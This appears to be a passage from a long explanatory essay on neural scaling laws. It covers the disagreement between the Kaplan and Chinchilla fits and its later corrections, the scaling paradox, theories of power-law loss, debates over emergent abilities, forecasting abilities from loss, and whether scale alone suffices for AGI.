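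L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (C/(6N))^(−β)

At the bottom of the curve the slope is zero, which happens when:

α × A × N^(−α) = β × B × D^(−β)

At this point, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. Solving for the two quantities gives:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and a company with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Kaplan's exponents recommend about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens.

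DeepMind tested its result by training a new model. Its largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve alone, because the team made a prediction about a model much larger than those it had fitted the curve to, and then built that model.

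The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use a model will often train a smaller one on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it.

### Why the two studies disagreed

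Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a real pattern but overestimated how fast the ideal model size grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the error to the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Training works best when the learning rate shrinks gradually, reaching its minimum as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and also used losses measured partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to stop there. This distortion was greatest at small budgets, where it favoured small models because they had got further through the schedule. The ideal size therefore looked too small at those budgets, which made its growth with compute look too fast.

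*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) develops a different explanation, based on how the OpenAI team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, a table that gives each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. This table can make up most of a tiny model but is a small share of a large one. One of the smallest networks in the study had two layers of width 128, which gives about 0.4 million parameters without the table, and the table adds another 6.4 million. For a network with 48 layers of width 1,600, the table adds only about 5 per cent. Going from the small network to the large one therefore multiplies the parameter count by 3,750 without embeddings but by only about 230 with them. A formula that uses the count without embeddings at small scale will exaggerate how fast models should grow.

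These explanations are compatible. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher, Diogo Almeida, blamed the original result on a bug, according to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. The headline claims that the mistake wasted a vast amount of compute, but the article begins with the fixed token count and learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had already criticised in 2022. Some compute was wasted, though, because leading companies trusted a fitted exponent and for about two years trained models that were too large for their data.

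### What the replication corrected

DeepMind's study also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the constants in the study's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered data on 245 training runs from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

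They traced the mismatch to two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which changes the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The more serious mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. This mistake also explained why the original study's margin of error for the exponent a was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

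| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants and Gopher's compute, the formulas above give a best model of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly Chinchilla. The corrected formulas therefore support the original advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text.

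The change in E, the irreducible loss, deserves more attention than it has had. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.23 above E under the original constants but only about 0.16 above it under the corrected ones, so an error in a fitting program had exaggerated the remaining room for improvement by almost half.

### The scaling paradox

All these curves show loss falling reliably, but with terrible returns. Toby Ord called this the scaling paradox in his January 2025 essay for Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox*. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On Kaplan's exponent, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power rather than exponentially, but Ord notes that the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3, and that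 they would rarely call a problem tractable if the power were 20. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute, and Ord observes that people in most fields would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss without changing the exponent, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues found for network designs.

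Ord's arithmetic is correct, but it treats the whole loss as the quantity to reduce. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, most of the loss is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. When compute C is split optimally between model size and training data, the reducible part falls as C^(−0.18), because αβ/(α + β) is about 0.18. Halving that part takes about 49 times the compute, far less than a million times. The 49-fold figure is the relevant one for useful abilities, because they can only come from lowering the reducible part. By definition, no predictor could lower the rest.

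Even a very small drop in loss can matter. The table below applies the corrected formula to Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Irreducible loss | Penalty for finite size | Penalty for finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is 0.026, or 1.3 per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores partly because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict or unimportant. If the whole difference came from one token in a hundred, perhaps the tokens that determine whether a proof is correct, Chinchilla would give each of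 those tokens about 13 times the probability that Gopher does.

Ord offers an economic answer to the paradox. When researchers discovered the scaling laws, companies were spending so little on training that they could afford to multiply their budgets thousands of times, and a system able to do much of the world's work would be worth an enormous outlay. Revenue might also grow faster than cost as models improve, even if the loss barely falls. Lu (2026) adds in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that "compute" in these formulas measures a model's work in the abstract, so how hard the next improvement is in practice depends on engineering efficiency as well as on the exponent.

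The returns are poor per FLOP, but whether they are poor per dollar depends on prices, which scaling laws do not include. Ord also argues from the paradox that a much more efficient way of learning must exist, because people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. Somebody who found it could use it in data centres already built for the inefficient method, and capabilities would jump suddenly. This is a good reason not to infer smooth progress from smooth scaling curves.

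### Why the curves are power laws

Nobody has a complete explanation for why error falls as a power law. One family of theories, which includes *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), starts from the geometry of the data. An image may consist of thousands of numbers, but real images vary in a much smaller number of independent ways, d. A model with more parameters, N, can divide this space of variation into smaller cells and fit each one separately. Halving the width of the cells in every direction takes 2^d times as many cells, so if error depends on cell width, it falls as N^(−c/d), where c depends on how smooth the target function is. This would explain why changing the network doesn't change the exponent, since d is a property of the data. It would also explain why the exponent is so small for language, which presumably varies in very many ways.

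The theory is easiest to test on artificial data, where the experimenter chooses d. With real text, researchers have to estimate d, often from a trained model's internal activations, which makes it hard to predict the exponent before measuring it. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this kind of analysis explained the power law but not the level at which error stops falling.

A rival theory, associated with the physicist Eric Michaud, treats language as a long list of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or continuing a list of prime numbers. Some skills are useful constantly and others almost never, and models learn the common ones first. Suppose the usefulness of the k-th most common skill falls as k^(−(1+α)). Once a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss is the sum over the rarer ones, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Loss therefore follows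 a power law even if the model learns each skill abruptly. Here too, the cleanest support comes from artificial tasks, where the experimenter sets the frequencies. Natural language has no agreed list of skills to count.

Newer work tries to calculate the exponents in advance. An online explainer, *scaling laws*, describes a 2026 formula by Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart that predicts the data exponent from two statistics of the text. One is how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model gets more context. Liu's explanation in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* is based instead on the network's internal representations. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, which adds a loss inversely proportional to the width. If depth grows in step with width, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the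 width, and this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent is close to the 0.34 or 0.35 in the Chinchilla formula. The match is encouraging, but several theories can produce an exponent near a third, and correctly predicting a new exponent would be much stronger evidence for a theory than matching a well-known one.

The choice between these theories matters for extrapolation. An engineer who knows why a curve is straight also knows what would make it bend.

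### Fitting errors and the limits of extrapolation

These formulas are hard to fit in practice, and *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) devotes a section to the problem. As described above, two of the best-resourced laboratories in the world got important numbers wrong because of a learning-rate schedule, a way of counting parameters, a rounded decimal and a program that stopped early. Outsiders caught the last two errors only because DeepMind had published a chart detailed enough to reverse-engineer. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fit.

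*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which draws on 485 published models, recommends using losses from partway through training as well as final ones, because they make the estimates more accurate. But these intermediate losses can mislead researchers who don't account for the learning rate, as they misled Kaplan and colleagues.

When the larger models of Hestness and colleagues had higher error than the curve predicted, the researchers took this as a sign that something was wrong with the training, adjusted the settings, and closed much of the gap. Catching training problems this way is sensible, and it may be the most useful day-to-day application of a scaling law. But it means that the published curves partly reflect how hard researchers worked to keep their models on them. Readers can't tell how many of the points fell on the line at the first attempt.

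A good fit is also weak evidence that a formula will predict accurately far beyond the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival in which the effects of parameters and data interact. Fitted to full sets of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation. Yet its error on the models furthest from the fitted range was roughly three times its error within that range in one dataset, and six times in another. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only an L-shaped selection of runs from one of these two datasets, the Chinchilla formula's error on the furthest models was about six times the rival's. With the full set, the two formulas were almost equally accurate on those models. The choice of small models to train can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

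The formulas above predict very different gains from more compute. The GPT-3 formula, which has no irreducible term, predicts that a thousandfold increase lowers the loss by 28 per cent. For the same increase from Chinchilla's budget, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a fall from 1.97 to 1.86, or about 6 per cent. The two teams used different text and tokens, so their loss values aren't comparable, but most of the gap between the percentages comes from E, the irreducible term. Researchers never observe E but infer it from how much the curve bends, and the curve bends least where models are small and cheap enough to train in large numbers.

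Kaplan's exponents can't all hold indefinitely. If the amount of data grows as C^0.27, and the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of data falls as D^(−0.095), then that limit falls only as C^(−0.026). Under the compute law, loss falls as C^(−0.050), about twice as fast on a logarithmic graph, so at some point the predicted loss must be lower than is achievable with the data. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that the trends must eventually flatten.

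Extrapolation is reliable when the next model uses the same kind of data and training as the last few and is perhaps ten or a hundred times larger. Chinchilla passed roughly this test, and OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs. Extrapolation is less reliable when conditions change. The Chinchilla formula assumes that training text is never repeated. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) found in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that when text is limited and the model must train on it repeatedly, the best model size keeps growing with compute instead of stopping at one parameter per 20 tokens.

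These formulas relate loss to compute and have no terms for time or for a model's abilities. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* points out that even when researchers correctly predict the loss, it is unclear how the change in loss will affect what a model does.

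## From lower prediction error to new abilities

The argument for AGI relies on the premise that a model can keep lowering its loss only by gaining broader abilities, which Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. This premise is very plausible in the abstract, but the link between loss and ability is much weaker than that between compute and loss.

### The pretraining thesis

What people write depends on facts, causes, logic and other people's motives, so a model could predict it perfectly only if it captured all of these. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the order in which a model would capture them. The losses below, in bits per character, are only illustrations, based on Gwern's experience of watching small networks learn to write one letter at a time.

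| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it guesses at random among 256 possible characters |
| about 5 | "e" is more common than "z", and a space comes every five characters or so |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how spelling and punctuation work |
| under 3 | Which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
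| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, so a few sentences at a time sound human |
| about 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

The early lessons reduce prediction error a lot because they help with nearly every character, whereas the later ones help only occasionally. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". Almost any reader notices the wrong pronoun. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random wastes one bit compared with a model that always picks "she". The correct sentence has 73 characters, so mastering the pronoun saves about 0.014 bits per character (Gwern puts it at under 0.02). Keeping track of whether somebody is alive or dead over ten sentences saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

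Gwern concludes that the last reductions in a model's prediction error require the most reasoning. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common associations, it can improve only on text where it has to work out what would happen, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or how a dozen schemers at a dinner will treat each other. In Gwern's illustration, a model whose sentences sound human still predicts text worse than a person does, by more than 0.4 bits per character, and closing that gap requires most of what we call intelligence.

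Training also has to find these abilities rather than shortcuts. Gwern argues that it does because shortcuts eventually take up too much space in the network. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure, so it memorises at first. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and eventually the procedure can predict them all in less space than memorising would take.

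Before GPT-3, Gwern found this logic impeccable but unconvincing. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't show that training will reach that loss. Doing so might take more text than exists, an impossibly large model or a different architecture. Or a model might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it worked, not because anyone had answered these doubts in theory. As of December 2020, Gwern knew of nobody on record who had correctly predicted its specific abilities.

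The remaining gap between GPT-3 and human performance at prediction was also large. Gwern guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's and used the scaling formula to estimate that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and the formula has no term for irreducible loss. Still, it shows that the thesis could be true even if models take a long time to reach human-level loss.

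### Falling loss without better reasoning

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) accepts that loss will keep falling, perhaps to the irreducible level, and that a model which captured every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. But nost rejects the assumption that models get smarter fast enough along the way. If most of the abilities that matter for AGI lie in the final sliver of loss, reaching them might take 100 more factors of ten in compute rather than one.

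GPT-3 seemed to show that the rate was high, but nost thought people had measured it badly. OpenAI had tested the model mostly by prompting, which means giving it a few solved examples and then a new question. A larger model may score higher on such a test because it is better at inferring the task from the examples. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. So either prompting failed to show most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size added very little.

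In the comments under the post, nost explained how loss could keep falling while abstract reasoning lagged behind. Someone who can't follow an advanced mathematics book can't summarise it, but can still shrink the file with ordinary compression software. A model might likewise use simple learned patterns to store more and more text compactly, then answer questions by blending many stored passages, so that its writing would look increasingly like reasoning.

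Another writer in the exchange, janus, gave the example of sorting a list of five numbers. GPT-3 did this correctly 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 per cent after ten examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like Python documentation. nost took this variation as a sign that GPT-3 was blending memories, since a real sorting procedure would not depend on the wording. janus thought GPT-3 had learned the procedure but often failed to use it, which is also consistent with the percentages.

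nost expected larger models to be useful but "banal", with abstract reasoning remaining a weakness, and that forecast has aged badly. Models have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Patel pointed out to Sutton. (By the time the post appeared, nost no longer endorsed all of it.) But companies also put those models through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that lower pretraining loss was enough. The narrower objection still stands: nobody can tell from a falling loss alone whether a model is getting better at reasoning or at recall.

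### Abilities that appear suddenly

nost also believed that larger models get slightly better at everything and hardly ever acquire an ability all at once. The following year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent counterexamples. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. On a graph, the score stays near chance as compute grows and then rises well above it.

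GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

An instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, and it beat chance. This supports the scaling hypothesis, because GPT-3's failure came from too little scale. It also suggests that new abilities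 are hard to forecast, since the people who knew GPT-3 best had misdiagnosed the problem.

The amount of compute needed for an ability to appear varies between models. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before they could do the same arithmetic. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a later model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more training text and better filtering.

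### How scoring creates jumps

Many of these jumps have a simple explanation, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out and tested. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the examiner gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then:

probability of an exact answer = p^L

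Even if p improves smoothly, p^L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

| Accuracy on each token | Exact ten-token answer | Exact 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right rises from 35 to 90 per cent. For a 100-token answer, it rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. Someone who looked only at the long answers would think the model had suddenly acquired an ability, although its accuracy on each token had risen by just nine percentage points.

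Small tests make this worse. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so the graph will usually show no ability even though the model has a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, scores jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. Even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict scoring when they were tested on many more questions. The researchers also produced jumps in image-recognition networks, which had shown none before, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

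They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claims of emergence. Over 92 per cent of the claimed jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench scores that use these measures. The researchers also ran a more convincing, direct test. For some tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

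The formula is only approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, because errors aren't independent and some tokens matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement that identified 9 per cent of tokens in natural text as key. Loss on those tokens closely tracked task performance, while loss on the rest had almost no relation to it. If only nine tokens in a 100-token answer can ruin it, a model with 0.90 accuracy on those nine succeeds 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.003 per cent if all 100 mattered. Long answers should therefore produce gentler jumps than the table suggests. The measurement also supports Gwern's view that the average loss can hide the part that matters.

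### Which jumps survive

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this, finding that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores remained near chance. But they considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also don't think Schaeffer's work fully explains away emergence.

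The best evidence for a jump that doesn't depend on how a test is scored comes from Du and colleagues. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model stayed at chance level until its loss reached about 2.2.

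For the two multiple-choice exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. It began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score is less clear-cut because it was already improving above a loss of 2.2, although they argue that this needn't mean the models were getting better at the exams. Once loss fell below the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the curve shows a long flat stretch followed by a bend rather than a sudden jump.

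Some jumps in ability depend on the model's number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without enough layers, however its answers are scored, because each layer can carry out only part of the search. It is unclear how often this matters for ordinary tasks, because a model that writes out its intermediate steps may not need to do them all in one pass.

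A jump that comes from scoring can also be real to the people who use the model. If a model adds 2,517 and 3,642 and answers 1,159 instead of 6,159, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is useless to an accountant. As janus argued in reply to nost, there are many tasks that a model can't do at all unless it can do them well enough. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but improves smoothly under a finer measure. It should for the accountant, but it may not for a forecaster, because the finer measure can give advance warning.

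That warning is only useful if the forecaster also knows how capable a model must be to pass a given task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the problem using a hidden score that rises as a × log(scale) + b and a task that a model passes once its score exceeds some threshold. The score is easy to extrapolate, but forecasters can't use it to predict when a model will pass, or how much compute that will take, without knowing the threshold, which differs from task to task.

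### Forecasting abilities before training

The best-known attempt to forecast a model's abilities is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code. It fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI then tried something harder. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted the formula:

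−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The company recorded its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This result was impressive because the company committed to its prediction in advance and extrapolated a thousandfold. But the 15 missing problems matter, because the formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least once, given a great many attempts (the logarithm of zero is undefined). It can therefore forecast how a weak ability will strengthen, but not an ability that small models lack entirely, which is the kind Wei and colleagues were writing about.

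The same report contains a clear failure of extrapolation. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 did far better on it than any of OpenAI's earlier models, even though those models had got worse as they grew and extending that trend would have meant a still lower score for GPT-4.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later extended OpenAI's formula to the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes weak abilities easier to measure. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). The number of attempts affects both the fitted exponent and how well small models predict large ones, so a forecaster can choose k partly to make the forecast more reliable.

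### Predicting scores on other tasks

Programming is a favourable case, because a computer can check thousands of attempts automatically. For tests in general, researchers have tried several ways to predict scores from compute, known as downstream scaling laws. Some fit the score directly to compute, while others first predict the loss and then the score from the loss. Observational scaling laws avoid new training runs by comparing existing models from various organisations.

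*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the results as much noisier than those for loss, although accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training conditions. It also warns that comparisons of existing models can mislead, because training on the test task can make scores look more predictable and newer models may differ from older ones in more than compute.

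Predicting abilities from the loss works better, provided that the training data stays the same. In Du's experiments, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters got about the same scores when they had the same loss, however they had reached it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found this held across changes in architecture and even in the tokenizer. But when the training data differs, two models with equal loss can have quite different abilities. So the pretraining thesis holds best for one company's models trained on one body of text. Even then, we can infer from equal loss only that two models will have similar abilities, and can't predict what those abilities will be.

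*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and sorted its 46 tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, they got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on the C4 dataset when compared at the same loss on held-out C4 text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared them at the same loss on computer code instead, the C4 models looked better.

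Some of this irregularity probably comes from the experiments rather than the abilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend over a narrow range of losses, but another group's models showed one over a wider range. In the later paper, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the tiny models in such studies need far more careful tuning than researchers usually give them. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no scaling law even for the loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Better-tuned small models might therefore make scores easier to predict too. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their 39 per cent figure describes current practice, and it may not be a permanent limit.

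*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But accuracy on most tasks changes little from one measurement to the next, so the average error can be small even if the prediction is far off for the one task that suddenly improves.

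Averages over many tasks are much easier to forecast than individual abilities. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites a study in which scores on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks followed a predictable S-curve. Averaging smooths out sudden jumps on individual tasks. Suppose a model fails each of 200 tasks completely until it reaches some threshold of compute, and the thresholds are scattered at random on a log scale across a 10,000-fold range. Each tenfold increase in compute will add about 50 passes, give or take six, so the average score will rise steadily by about 25 points, even if nobody can predict which tasks the model will pass next. A company could therefore be confident that its next model will be better overall without knowing whether it will be able to find flaws in other people's software.

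Even the average across abilities will improve smoothly only if their thresholds are spread over a range of losses. All four of the late-starting tests in Du's experiments, the two exams and the two sets of mathematics problems, began to improve at about the same loss. Two are Chinese counterparts of the other two, which makes the match less surprising, but school mathematics and professional exams are not much alike. If many abilities depend on one underlying skill, such as reasoning in several steps, they will emerge together and the average will jump.

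## The scaling hypothesis: whether scale is enough for AGI

Bigger models have kept getting better on average, although nobody can predict exactly what the next one will be able to do. The scaling hypothesis extends this trend to AGI. The evidence from 2026 strongly supports some versions of the hypothesis but hardly bears on others.

### The strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern's strong version of the scaling hypothesis holds that, to reach AGI, researchers who have a scalable architecture only need to train ever larger networks on varied enough data. Attention and convolution qualify because they work on many kinds of data with little change. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares this to biology, where human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

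As Toby Ord recalls in his essay for Forethought, AI researchers before the 2020s mostly looked to new architectures rather than scale for progress. Gwern called DeepMind's version of this view the "weak scaling hypothesis". As Gwern described it, DeepMind planned to reproduce a mammalian brain module by module, with long-term memory, exploration, a learned model of the world and so on. Each module would be large and expensive, so compute mattered, but people had to invent each one. Once the assembled system was as intelligent as a rat, reaching human intelligence would mostly take more of the same. Gwern expected this to take another decade or two of steady work.

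OpenAI, by contrast, bet on scale. It had less money than Google and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it used simple algorithms and simple network designs, and relied on making the networks large. Gwern thought that rivals could easily afford to copy GPT-3 and held back only because they didn't believe the scaling hypothesis. Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, nobody else had trained a comparable model even a tenth as large.

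This is an outsider's account of both companies. The contrast soon faded, and by May 2022, when Gwern wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritising scale. After ChatGPT came out, Google merged the two and had them work on a competitor, Gemini. Since then, people have argued less about whether to scale and more about whether anything else is needed.

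### Scale as a way to find missing ideas

On a third reading, important ideas are still missing, but compute is the best way to find them. Researchers with more compute can test more ideas, and test them on models large enough for the results to be informative. The models can also do some of the research. DeepMind's view in 2020 was close to this. Gwern quotes it as valuing compute as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms".

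Researchers spent a lot of compute on early automated searches for better network designs, but Gwern, who had been very interested in them, concluded in 2022 that they were a waste compared with scaling up a standard model. Those programs could only choose among options that people had laid out, whereas a model that reads papers and writes its own experiments can search much more widely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space reported that Pachocki considered it the automated research intern he had wanted.

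If this reading is right, the dispute between the strong and weak hypotheses has less bearing on timelines than it seems to. AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a missing ingredient, because scaled-up models might find it. But the timing would then depend on a discovery, which scaling curves can't predict.

### What would refute each version

The strong hypothesis is hard to refute because it leaves so much open. In its most general form, it claims:

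Some architecture, trained with some method at some scale, would be an AGI.

One success would prove that some combination of architecture, training and scale produces AGI, but no number of failures can disprove it, because each failed model rules out only one combination. Anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system that a large enough network could imitate already accepts something like this. The claim that a scalable architecture plus "whatever training works" is enough for AGI is therefore close to a truism, and too weak for a company to base a budget on.

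In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) reach a similar verdict, although they use "weak" and "strong" differently from Gwern. Experiments can refute their weak version, which is that error falls as a power law in compute. Their strong version is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls. They argue that nobody can refute this, because it doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when.

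The claim about error has already held up in tests. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on Gwern's website, sensibly proposes that scaling should count as disappointing only if results are worse than the known power laws predict. Before GPT-3, Gwern expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but they hadn't bent at 175 billion.

To make the claim about AGI testable, its advocates would have to commit to something like today's transformers, trained by pretraining and reinforcement learning, and state a budget and the abilities the result must have. They could equally be asked the question Gwern put in 2020 to people who were sure that AGI was far off: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?"

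The weak hypothesis would be false if companies reached AGI by enlarging what they already had, or if somebody built AGI on a small computer. But its defenders can also avoid refutation by calling almost any change an important new component. For example, a sceptic can say that training models to reason at length was the missing piece, and that pretraining alone would have stalled. A believer can reply that Gwern's essay had already described a huge transformer at the core of an agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks.

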